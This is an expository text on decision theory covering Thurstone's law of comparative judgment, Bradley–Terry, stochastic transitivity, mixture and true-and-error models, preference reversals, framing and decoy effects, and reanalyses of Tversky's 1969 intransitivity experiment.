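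In this general form the law has too many unknowns to be useful, since every pair of options can have its own correlation. Thurstone therefore simplified it in steps. If r is the same for all pairs, a scale of five options has nine unknowns and ten observed proportions, which is just enough to solve for them. In his simplest version, Case V, all the standard deviations are equal and the correlations are zero. With the standard deviation as the unit of measurement, d(x,y) is √2 and

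P(x,y) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / √2).

Case V can fail even with three options. The person's choices provide three proportions, but the utilities have only two independent gaps, so the model requires t(x,z) = t(x,y) + t(y,z). Thurstone later stressed in *The Measurement of Value* that the law allows such checks of internal consistency even though its unit is "frankly subjective".

For a single judge, Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the options makes the impressions normally distributed, so he did not regard normality as an assumption. But when many people each answer once, the law has to assume that the differences between people are normal too. He thought this assumption was safe as long as the group was not split by prejudices for or against particular features.

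### A consistent person who chooses in circles

If three options have mean utilities of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3, and each impression has a standard deviation of 1, Case V gives the following choice probabilities.

| Pair | Gap in utility | Gap divided by √2 | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.611 |
| y and z | 0.3 | 0.212 | 0.584 |
| x and z | 0.7 | 0.495 | 0.690 |

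If the person answers all three questions in each round and forms fresh impressions for each question, they choose x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.611 × 0.584 × 0.310, or 11.1%. The reverse cycle has probability 0.389 × 0.416 × 0.690, or 11.2%. A person with a perfectly ordered utility function therefore produces a cycle in about 22% of rounds. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would produce one in 25%.

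That 25% is also the maximum for Case V. Let p, q and r be the three probabilities in the table, where r is now the chance of choosing x over z. The cycle rate is pq(1−r) + (1−p)(1−q)r. Since p and q are at least one half, the rate does not increase as r increases. In Case V r is never smaller than p, so the rate is at most its value when r equals p, which is p(1−p) and therefore at most a quarter. Larger gaps between the options lower the rate quickly. If the three utilities were three times as far apart, the person would choose in a circle in only about 9% of rounds.

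This result depends on the person forming a fresh impression of each option for every question. If they formed one impression of each option at the start of a round and used it for all three questions, their choices would never form a cycle, because any three numbers can be put in order. The choice probabilities would still be 0.611, 0.584 and 0.690, so these probabilities do not determine how often a person's choices form a cycle.

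### The logistic version

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a similar model in 1952, and Luce gave it a theoretical basis in 1959. In the Bradley–Terry model each option has a positive strength v, and

P(x,y) = v(x) / [v(x) + v(y)].

If s(x) is the logarithm of v(x), this becomes

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(x) − s(y)]),

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It is the standard model for turning human comparisons of language-model answers into scores. Luce derived it from the assumption that the odds of choosing x rather than y do not depend on what else is available.

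In practice the Bradley–Terry model is hard to tell apart from Case V. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply along a chain. In the example above, the odds are 1.57 to 1 for x over y and 1.40 to 1 for y over z, so they must be 2.21 to 1 for x over z. That is a probability of 0.688, compared with 0.690 under Case V. An experimenter would need very many choices to detect the difference.

The multiplication rule implies that, if the answers are independent, cycles in either direction are equally likely, whatever the scores. A large excess of cycles in one direction, of the kind regret theory predicts, would therefore count against Bradley–Terry with independent answers in a way that a high total number of cycles would not.

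Case V and Bradley–Terry are both *random utility models*, in which a chooser maximises a utility that varies randomly from occasion to occasion. Bradley–Terry results if the noise on each option is independent and follows a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, because the difference between two Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution. Many other random utility models allow patterns of choice that both of these exclude.

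### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

To see what a noise model rules out, researchers replace transitivity with conditions on choice probabilities. Each condition below applies when P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least one half.

| Condition | P(x,z) must be at least | Share of possible combinations that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | one half | 75% |
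| Moderate stochastic transitivity | the smaller of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | the larger of P(x,y) and P(y,z) | 25% |

The last column assumes that every combination of the three probabilities, each between 0 and 1, is equally likely. The conditions differ more when there are more options. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) counts the possible orderings of the choice probabilities, using a very slightly stricter version of the moderate condition. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in seventeen of the orderings that weak transitivity allows.

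Strong stochastic transitivity holds if each option has a fixed utility and the noise is independent and identically distributed across options. The choice probability then depends only on the gap in utility. If x has at least as much utility as y, and y at least as much as z, the gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z. Case V and Bradley–Terry therefore both imply strong stochastic transitivity.

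It can fail if the noise is not identically distributed. Someone who knows two restaurants well may reliably pick the slightly better one, but choose almost at random between either of them and a third they have never tried.

Strong stochastic transitivity can also fail if the noise is correlated, as in an example that He and Natenzon trace to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and, in a later version, to Savage. A child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the first bicycle but still can't decide between it and the pony. In Thurstone's general formula, let the plain bicycle and the pony have a utility of 0 and the bicycle with the bell 0.2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Let the impressions of the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.99, since a child who is keen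 on one bicycle at a given moment will be keen on the other. The child then chooses the bicycle with the bell over the plain one 92% of the time and the plain bicycle over the pony 50% of the time. But the child chooses the bicycle with the bell over the pony only 56% of the time, and strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92%.

The child has a stable utility for every option, so a violation of the strong condition does not refute stable utility. It does refute the idea that a choice probability depends only on the two options' scores. Suppose P(x,y) never falls when the score of x rises and never rises when the score of y does. Then replacing y with the lower-scoring z cannot reduce the chance of choosing x, and replacing y with the higher-scoring x cannot reduce the chance of being chosen over z. Together, these two facts are the strong condition. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic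 EU*, gives a theorem that includes the converse, that strong stochastic transitivity and one further condition guarantee that such scores exist.

Thurstone's general formula does imply moderate stochastic transitivity, as long as no two options' impressions are perfectly correlated. Let a be the gap in utility between x and y, and b the gap between y and z. The standard deviation d(x,z) cannot exceed d(x,y) + d(y,z). The ratio that determines P(x,z) is therefore at least

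(a + b) / [d(x,y) + d(y,z)],

and this number always lies between a/d(x,y) and b/d(y,z), so it is at least as large as the smaller of them.

He and Natenzon prove a converse, that any moderately transitive choice probabilities over a finite set of options can be written as an increasing function of a utility difference divided by a distance. The distance represents how hard the two options are to compare. So if comparisons can differ in difficulty in this way, choices that violate only the strong condition are consistent with a stable utility, and a critic would need to find violations of the moderate condition.

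### Rankings that change from question to question

The general definition of a random utility model does not require a stable mean for each option. It requires only that on each occasion the person has some utility for every option and chooses the highest. Ignoring ties, those utilities put the options in order, so for choices between pairs the model amounts to a random draw from a set of rankings. Regenwetter and colleagues call this a mixture model. The probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of all the rankings that place x above y:

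P(x,y) = Σ P(ranking), summed over rankings with x above y.

A mixture of transitive rankings need not satisfy even weak stochastic transitivity. The dissertation adviser who always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom has three rankings of the places, ABC, BCA and CAB, and each applies a third of the time. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

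Mixtures do have to satisfy a different condition, the *triangle inequality*:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The argument about Bob's adviser applies generally. The rankings with x above y and those with y above z overlap by at least P(x,y) + P(y,z) − 1, and x is above z throughout the overlap, so P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) can be at most 1. For Bob's choices it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7, or 1.1, so no mixture of rankings can produce them. For the adviser with three rankings it is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, or exactly 1, the most a mixture can produce. Regenwetter and colleagues note that with up to five options, any forced-choice probabilities that satisfy this inequality for every set of three can come from a mixture of rankings. With more than five options, they must meet further conditions to come from a mixture.

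With three options, the triangle inequality admits two thirds of the possible combinations of choice probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity admits three quarters. The triangle inequality is therefore more restrictive by this measure, even though it allows some majority cycles and weak stochastic transitivity allows none. A person whose majority choices are transitive can still violate the triangle inequality, as Bob's adviser does.

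How often a mixture of rankings produces cycles within a round depends on when the ranking changes. The adviser would never choose in a circle if Jim asked her all three questions on the same day. But someone who picked one of her three rankings at random for each question would choose in one direction round the circle with probability (2/3)³ and in the other with probability (1/3)³, a total of 1/3. That is more than the 1/4 that coin tossing produces, even though the person has a transitive ranking at every moment.

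Mixtures are harder to reconcile with a stable utility than Thurstone's model is. They require only that the frequencies of the rankings be stable, and even those often can't be inferred from the choice probabilities. For example, someone who ranks the options xyz half the time and zyx the other half chooses each option in each pair 50% of the time, and so does someone who uses all six possible rankings equally often. The adviser does have a stable aim, to walk as little as possible, but to an observer who doesn't know where she teaches, her choices look like noise, and he can't infer the aim from them.

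### True preferences and errors

The mixture model does not allow for mistaken answers. The opposite approach assumes that a person has definite preferences while answering a set of questions but sometimes gives the wrong answer. Birnbaum (2011) defends a version of this approach, the *true-and-error model*, in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a reply to Regenwetter and colleagues.

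His main objection is that choice probabilities discard the most important evidence. Someone could choose in a circle in every round, going one way in two thirds of the rounds and the other way in the rest. This person would produce exactly the adviser's percentages and satisfy the triangle inequality, although their answers would not be transitive in any round. To distinguish the two people, an experimenter must record which answers occurred together in the same round.

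In the true-and-error model, a person's true preferences stay the same throughout a block of questions, and each answer has some chance of being an error, independently of the others. The true preferences may be intransitive, and they may differ between people or change between blocks. A stable utility is the special case in which a person's true preferences are transitive and never change.

To estimate the error rate, the experimenter asks the same question twice within a block. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers the safer of two gambles, and e the error rate for that question, which must be below one half. The probability of choosing the safer gamble both times is

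p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²,

because the person either prefers it and makes no errors or prefers the other gamble and makes two. The probability of giving different answers is 2e(1−e), whatever p is. The model also makes a prediction that could be wrong, namely that switches from safer to riskier are as common as switches from riskier to safer.

Suppose a person picks the safer gamble half the time overall. If they draw a new ranking for each question, as independent mixture models assume, their two answers to a question repeated within a block should differ 50% of the time. If they have a true preference that changes only between blocks, and an error rate of 10%, their answers should differ 18% of the time.

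Birnbaum illustrates the danger of ignoring this with invented data, which are evidence about the method but not about people. In 200 rounds of three questions, the answers form a cycle in one direction 71 times and in the other 11 times. The overall proportions satisfy the triangle inequality, so by that test the person might be transitive. But a model of independent draws predicts only about 55 and 7 cycles, and fits the full set of answer patterns badly. A true-and-error model fits almost perfectly with a true cycle in 66% of rounds, a transitive ranking in the other 34%, and error rates of about 20%. The best version without true cycles fits worse than independent draws, even with one error rate raised to 50%.

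Regenwetter and colleagues reasonably object to error models in general. People often choose each of two options about half the time, and a theory that attributes this to error rates near 50% explains very little. Regenwetter's group thinks the error approach makes sense mainly for people who are already quite consistent. Birnbaum replies that researchers can measure the error rate directly by repeating questions, so theorists cannot set it to whatever value fits their theory. This method assumes that true preferences stay the same during a block, and the blocks must be long enough that people don't simply remember their earlier answers.

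The table shows which conditions each model guarantees when the choice probabilities are known exactly.

| Model | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities with independent, identically distributed noise | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed mean utilities with normal noise of any variances and correlations, none perfectly correlated | yes | yes | no | yes |
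| Any mixture of rankings | no | no | no | yes |
| One true ranking, same error rate for every pair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One true ranking, different error rates | yes | no | no | no |
| Several true patterns, cycles allowed, with errors | no | no | no | no |

Bob's adviser belongs in the fifth row. He could have a single firm ranking and make errors 10% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% on the third. It would be a little odd for him to make the most errors on the pair furthest apart in his ranking, but the model allows it.

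### Expected utility with noise against its rivals

None of these models yet involves expected utility. Thurstone's scale measures how far apart two options are by how reliably a person chooses between them, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's uses the gambles the person would accept, and the two need not agree. To combine them, researchers usually assume that a gamble's stable value is its expected utility and that noise is added when the person compares two gambles. They can treat prospect theory and other rivals the same way and then compare how well each theory fits with noise included.

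Two papers did this in the same issue of *Econometrica*, with different kinds of noise. Orme and Hey added normal noise to the difference between the gambles' values. The size of this noise did not depend on the question, as Hey (1999) explains in *Comparing Theories*, so the formula for choice probabilities is the same as in Thurstone's Case V. For many subjects, Orme and Hey could not show that several of the more general theories were better than expected utility. This is only modest support for expected utility, because when answers are noisy, a theory with extra parameters can be closer to the truth without improving the fit to one person's answers enough to pass a statistical test.

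Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, instead gave every choice the same chance of being an error. They wanted to improve on earlier tests, which counted how many people's answers were consistent with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Hey illustrates the problem with ten questions on which expected utility allows only ten "left" answers or ten "right" answers. Someone who answers "left" once and "right" nine times violates expected utility, but is surely closer to it than someone who alternates. A likelihood method takes account of this difference because one error is much more probable than five.

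Across 23 data sets and several thousand choices, Camerer and Harless found four theories that each give the best fit for their degree of simplicity. From simplest to most complex, they are expected value, expected utility, prospect theory and "mixed fanning", in which the lines in Camerer's diagrams spread apart in one region and draw together in another. The choice among them depends on how much simplicity a researcher will give up for a better fit.

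Expected utility fit choices well when both gambles in a pair had the same possible outcomes, and badly when they did not. Kahneman and Tversky's choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000 is of the second kind, since only the risky option can pay nothing. This suggests that the theory fails mainly when one gamble has a possible outcome that the other lacks. Noise with the same error rate for every choice does not explain this difference in fit.

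If the error rate is constant, any two utility functions that imply the same answers fit equally well, so the data show which gamble a person prefers but not by how much. If the noise applies to the difference in value, the size of the difference can be estimated from how often the person errs. For someone who picks one gamble over another 60% of the time, and a third over a fourth 95% of the time, the estimated gap in utility is about six and a half times as large in the second pair. This estimate assumes that the noise has the same spread in both pairs. If the second pair is merely easier to compare, as the two bicycles are, the estimated gap is too large.

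Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five noise models, each combined with expected utility and with rank-dependent utility, a theory that weights probabilities in the same way as cumulative prospect theory. He concluded that the choice of noise model may matter far more for predicting choices than the choice between the two theories. A poor fit can therefore result from the wrong noise model, even when expected utility correctly describes the underlying values.

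## The view that preferences are constructed when the question is asked

Noise models such as Thurstone's treat a choice as an imperfect reading of a value that the person already has. On the third view, people often have no such value until they are asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people who face complex or unfamiliar options work out a preference on the spot instead of looking it up on a "master list". He thinks they are often like the umpire in a baseball joke who says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", meaning that his call is what makes a pitch a ball or a strike.

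The view can be tested by asking for the same preference in two equivalent ways. If people have stored values, both ways should produce the same ranking, apart from noise, just as a balance and a spring scale agree about which of two stones is heavier because both respond to a weight the stones already have. Slovic calls this *procedure invariance*. The matching requirement for different descriptions of the same options is *description invariance*.

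### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Bet H offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Bet L offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets have almost the same average payoff. Many people choose H over L but demand a higher price to sell L than to sell H, a pattern psychologists call a *preference reversal*.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the effect before they tested it, because their earlier work suggested that people attend mostly to probabilities when they choose and mostly to sums of money when they name a price. They asked 173 students to choose between the bets in six such pairs and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The choices and prices were hypothetical.

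| | Higher price on H | Higher price on L |
|---|---|---|
| Chose H | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose L | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose H, they later priced L higher about five times in six. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen H. Students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose. These ratings were as high when they reversed as when they did not, so indifference is a poor explanation for the reversals.

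Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether errors could produce the results in the table. They assumed that a person truly favours H with probability p, and makes mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Then p(1−p) equals the product of the two consistent cells minus the product of the two reversal cells, divided by the total share of consistent answers minus the total share of reversals. The table gives about 0.29, but p(1−p) can never exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits. The nearest possible value, p = ½, implies that the two kinds of reversal are equally common, but one was about fourteen times as common as the other. The model also failed to fit the data from their other two experiments.

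In one of those experiments, 14 men played the bets for real money. Each answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before the last round. To sell a bet, a man named his price, and a roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he received it, and otherwise he played the bet. Under this scheme, nobody can gain by naming a price other than the bet's true value to him. Six of the men still reversed in every pair where they had chosen H, and another five reversed in some.

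Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a participant whose preferences reversed consistently between choosing and pricing. He chose the H bet over the L bet all three times, but he priced the H bet at 400 points each time and the L bet at 500, 650 and 550. His ranking never changed within either task, so it's hard to see either ranking as a slip.

Expected utility allows some mismatches of this kind. Someone who pays to play a bet ends up with less money whatever the outcome, so the most they would pay can rank two bets differently from their choice between them. Under expected utility, selling prices must rank the bets the same way as the choice. Yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found more reversals with selling prices than with buying prices, the opposite of what we would expect if the reversals came from the payment.

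They later repeated the study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). For one pair, gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 88% put the higher price on L, as did 87% of those who had chosen H. For that pair, then, you could hardly predict which bet a gambler had chosen from which one he had priced higher.

Economists were sceptical of the finding. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit it as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They added incentives, controlled for income and the order of the tasks, allowed people to say that they were indifferent, and ran the sessions themselves. The reversals persisted. Grether and Plott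 concluded that the problem was more fundamental than a failure of transitivity and suggested that people might not be optimising anything.

### Cycles or mismatched answers

That conclusion assumes that reversals arise from how people answer different questions. They could also arise from accurate reports of intransitive preferences. Suppose someone prefers L to $5, $5 to H, and H to L. If they report these preferences accurately, they will price L above $5 and H below $5, but choose H over L. Regret theory allows such preferences, and Loomes and Sugden offered it as an explanation of reversals.

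Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, separated the two explanations by adding a sum of cash as an option. For example, someone who chose H over L but priced L at $6 and H at $3.50 would also choose between H and $4.50, and between L and $4.50, a sum that lies between the two prices. Their answers to these two questions can combine in four ways.

| L or $4.50? | H or $4.50? | Diagnosis |
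|---|---|---|
| L | $4.50 | Cycle: H over L, L over cash, cash over H |
| $4.50 | $4.50 | L overpriced |
| L | H | H underpriced |
| $4.50 | H | L overpriced and H underpriced |

In the second row, the person said that L was worth $6 but gave it up for $4.50. All three choices are consistent, and only the price of L is inconsistent with them. "Overpriced" here means only that the price is too high to match the choices, which might also be misleading.

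Between 40% and 50% of answers were reversals. Of the reversals they classified, Tversky and colleagues attributed 10% to cycles and nearly two thirds to overpricing of L alone. The remaining quarter or so involved underpricing of H, with or without overpricing of L. On these figures, theories that give up transitivity explain only a small part of the reversals.

The method has weaknesses, though. The experimenters fixed the cash sums in advance and could classify a reversal only if the sum fell between a person's two prices. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, point out that this discarded just under half of the reversals. It also biased the diagnosis, because in every remaining case the price of H was below the cash sum, so a choice between the two could show that the price was too low but never that it was too high. Loomes and Pogrebna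 (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, add that participants' pay depended only on which bet they priced higher, so they had no reason to get the amounts right, even though the diagnosis depends on them.

Loomes and Pogrebna therefore inferred what a bet was worth to each person from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. When they compared these values with the same person's choices between bets, the usual reversals largely disappeared, and most people satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. When they asked those people for prices directly, reversals were common again. People overpriced both kinds of bet relative to their choices, but they overpriced L far more. The 1990 diagnosis was therefore probably wrong in its details for gambles, but its main conclusion held up in a better test.

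It does less well for delayed payments. Tversky and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal there, with people tending to choose a smaller, earlier payment but to put a higher present value on a larger, later one. They attributed only about 15% of these cases to cycles. Li and Loomes took one of the pairs, £1,600 in eighteen months or £2,500 in five years, and asked people to choose between each payment and eleven immediate sums from £400 to £1,400, four times each. For example, someone who took the immediate money in 12 of the 44 choices for a given payment valued that payment at about £1,150. Li and Loomes found reversals at about the same rate as Tversky and colleagues, but they found substantial intransitivity in the choices themselves as well as overpricing. All the payments were hypothetical, so this result is not decisive, but it is a reason not to apply the 10% figure to other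 kinds of choice.

### Why the answers differ

The leading explanation for overpricing is that a price is a sum of money, so setting one draws attention to the sums in the bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. This barely distorts the price of H, because $4 is already close to what the bet is worth. For L, people start from $16, so the price stays too high. One participant who had reversed his preference said that he looked at the odds when choosing but at "relative point value" when bidding.

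Slovic describes several experiments that support this account. In one, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, which are not in the same units as a price. In another, a computer recorded what people looked at. Those who reversed had spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the others showed little difference.

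Noise could also contribute. A person who has only a vague idea of a bet's worth can plausibly name any price up to $16 for L, but only a price below $4 for H. Vagueness alone would then raise the price of L more often than the price of H. Loomes and Pogrebna trace this suggestion to Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith, who noted that the imbalance should reverse if people answer in probabilities instead of money. On this account, a person still has a value for each bet, but that value is a range, and the question affects which point in the range they report.

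Choices have a bias of their own, which is a problem for anyone who accepts all this but holds that choices reveal stable utilities while prices distort them. For gambles, that position is quite attractive, given the orderly choices that Loomes and Pogrebna found. But in an experiment that Slovic describes, people compared two road-safety programmes, of which the more expensive, at $55 million, saved more lives. Of those asked to choose, 67% took the more expensive one. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally good. The experimenters inferred from these answers which programme each person would have chosen, and only 4% of the inferred choices were for the one that saved more lives. Choosing the option that is better on the most important attribute is easy to justify and doesn't require anyone to say how much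 money a life is worth.

Neither method is obviously the accurate one. A researcher who tests the common ratio effect with prices, or collects ratings of AI outputs instead of comparisons, can't assume the other method would have produced the same ranking.

### The same outcomes described differently

Choices also violate description invariance. The best-known example is in Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), where respondents chose between two programmes to fight an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and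 a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

Prospect theory predicts this switch, because people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. But it can do so only after someone has classified the outcomes as gains or losses, and in this problem the wording determines which they are. A utility function over outcomes, such as the number of people alive at the end, must rank the programmes the same way in both versions.

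Some critics deny that the versions are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would make the first programme better in the first version. He found no framing effect when the wording included "exactly", though other researchers have found one. If Mandel is right, people are drawing reasonable inferences from the wording, and their preferences may be consistent.

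### Adding an option that nobody wants

The set of options on offer can also affect what people choose. Suppose a shop stocks two beers, one at $6 with a quality score of 50 and the other at $9 with a score of 70, and then adds a third at $7 with a score of 45. The third is a *decoy*: nobody has a reason to buy it, because it is worse than the first beer and costs more, but it is cheaper than the second.

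*Regularity* is the condition that adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular. If A is a set of options that includes x, and d is a new option, then

P(x chosen from A with d added) ≤ P(x chosen from A).

Every random utility model implies this. Whenever x has the highest utility in the larger set, it also has the highest in the smaller one. So the person would choose x from the smaller set every time they would choose it from the larger one, and there may be other times when they would choose x from the smaller set but d from the larger. The argument works for any distribution of noise and any correlation between the options, as long as adding d does not change the utilities of the rest. It covers Thurstone's general model and mixtures of rankings. It also covers prospect theory, if each gamble keeps its own value and the noise doesn't depend on what else is available.

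In 1982 the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto tested regularity with choices among products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Adding a decoy tended to increase the share of people who chose the option that was better than the decoy in every respect. This makes sense on the constructive view, because a person who doesn't know how to trade price against quality can still see that one beer is better than the decoy, and that is a reason to pick it.

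Later attempts to replicate the effect had mixed results. In 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found it when numbers described every attribute, but it usually vanished when people saw pictures or tried the products. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported the same year that most of their attempts had failed. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect should not appear if people fail to notice that the decoy is worse or already have a firm preference between the other two. Their reply is reasonable, but it narrows the effect. The decoy effect is good evidence that no random utility model covers all choices, but it does little to show that decoys matter much when people choose among things they can see or taste.

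### Whether people discover their preferences with practice

Plott later proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* to reconcile reversals with stable preferences. On this view, people have consistent preferences but don't have ready access to them. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and they find out what they want through practice, feedback and incentives.

Some market experiments support the view that preferences are constructed when the question is asked. Reversals survived when participants could trade the bets, and when experimenters exploited inconsistent participants as money pumps. But Slovic reports that two teams, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, and Grether and Cox (1996), eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Grether and Cox compared people's decisions in matched market and non-market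 tasks in *The preference reversal phenomenon*. In some experiments with repetition, the remaining reversals ran about equally in both directions, as simple errors would.

These results show that people can learn to be consistent, but not that they already had a consistent preference. Someone who keeps losing money because they overprice L can stop the losses by lowering the price, whether or not they have learned what L is worth to them. The repeated choices in Spicer and colleagues' data also became steadier, but did not fit expected utility reliably better. A more informative experiment would push one group towards high prices at the start and another towards low ones. Practice should bring both groups to the same prices if people are discovering a preference, but could leave them at different prices if they are constructing one.

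Plott's hypothesis also offers little help with decisions that people make only a few times, such as Slovic's examples of jobs, homes and surgery. People also get little practice at pricing clean air. In an experiment Slovic describes, 41% of respondents chose better air quality over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who design surveys to value such goods should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping respondents to build a value they can defend. They recommended multi-attribute utility theory, which gives each option a single score. They accepted a utility function as the result, provided nobody claimed that respondents already had it before the survey.

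## Are the observed cycles more than noise?

No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, but random slips and changing rankings can make people's choices cyclic even when their preferences are not. Psychologists and economists have argued since 1969 about which observed cycles these explain, and much of the argument concerns an experiment on eight students.

### Tversky's experiment

Tversky used five gambles, each of which paid a prize or nothing.

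| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in figures and showed the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Neighbouring discs look much alike, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The discs for a and e are easy to tell apart, so he expected the same people to take e over a for its better chance of winning. Anyone who chooses like this is using a lexicographic semiorder, and their choices must form a cycle somewhere.

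Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session. He kept the eight who usually chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and made 20 choices in total for each of the ten possible pairs, which were mixed with other gambles so that the students would not remember their earlier choices.

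One of the eight students chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which rules out cycles in a person's majority choices, and all the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted. The violations were statistically significant for five students by his test. One student said he chose the gamble with the higher prize when the two gambles were close, and the one with the higher probability when they were far apart. Yet when Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

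The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students tested in a single session, 13 met the screening criterion on the original set. Only six met it when Tversky widened the steps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the steps in the prizes.

Tversky argued that the screening did not matter, because he was asking whether anyone's choices reliably form a cycle, not whether most people's do. That is a fair defence, but it means we can't use his results to estimate how common cycles are.

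### The wrong distribution

Tversky used a likelihood-ratio test to compare two models of a student's choices. The first set every choice probability equal to the observed proportion. The second did the same, except that it replaced each proportion that conflicted with transitivity with one half. Tversky treated twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom for each proportion replaced.

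The chi-square distribution is correct for a hypothesis that fixes probabilities at exact values, but weak stochastic transitivity only requires some probabilities to be at least one half. Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads at least half the time, and the coin is fair. About half of all large samples will contain at least as many heads as tails. These samples fit the hypothesis perfectly, so the statistic is exactly zero, whereas a chi-square variable is almost never zero. With ten pairs of gambles and many permissible rankings, the correct distribution is more complicated and depends on the shape of the permitted region near the best-fitting probabilities.

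The mathematical psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with the correct distribution in 1985. Only one student's violation was still significant.

Tversky's statistic could also be too large. For the student described above, he obtained 11.82 by resetting three proportions, which amounts to keeping *a* at the top of the ranking. Moving *a* to the bottom fits the answers better and lowers the statistic to 9.33.

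Few researchers noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. Fewer than ten of these acknowledged that Iverson and Falmagne had overturned Tversky's analysis. In 2005 Iverson and two other co-authors compared several models with Bayesian methods, and Tversky's account performed best. But none of the models allowed for people switching between transitive rankings.

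### Testing for changing rankings

The example of the adviser with three classrooms shows that even a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not prove that anyone had cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested the triangle inequality instead. Five gambles give 20 such inequalities, and they tested all of them at once using the correct distribution.

Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline. The violation by the student who chose a over e only 15% of the time was not close to significant (p = 0.34). This student chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so a mixture of rankings would have to put a above e at least 30% of the time. The student chose a over e in three of 20 choices, and 30% would have been six. Majority choices can therefore look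 cyclic and still be almost compatible with a mixture of rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier studies. The proportions violated the mixture model in 12 sets, and significantly in four. Testing 107 sets at the 5% level can easily produce four or five false positives, so these violations are no evidence of cycles. The pooled results are also poor evidence that individuals are transitive, because people with opposite cyclic preferences can together produce proportions that fit the model. Some of the studies also let people go back and change their answers, which undermines the assumption that the answers are independent.

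Regenwetter and colleagues put more weight on their own experiment, for which they recruited 18 students at the University of Illinois without any screening. The students chose among three sets of five gambles:

- Tversky's gambles with the prizes updated for inflation, from $22.40 to $28.00
- cash gambles that all had an average payoff of $8.80, which makes the choice harder
- gambles for prizes such as 40 coffees or about seven paperbacks

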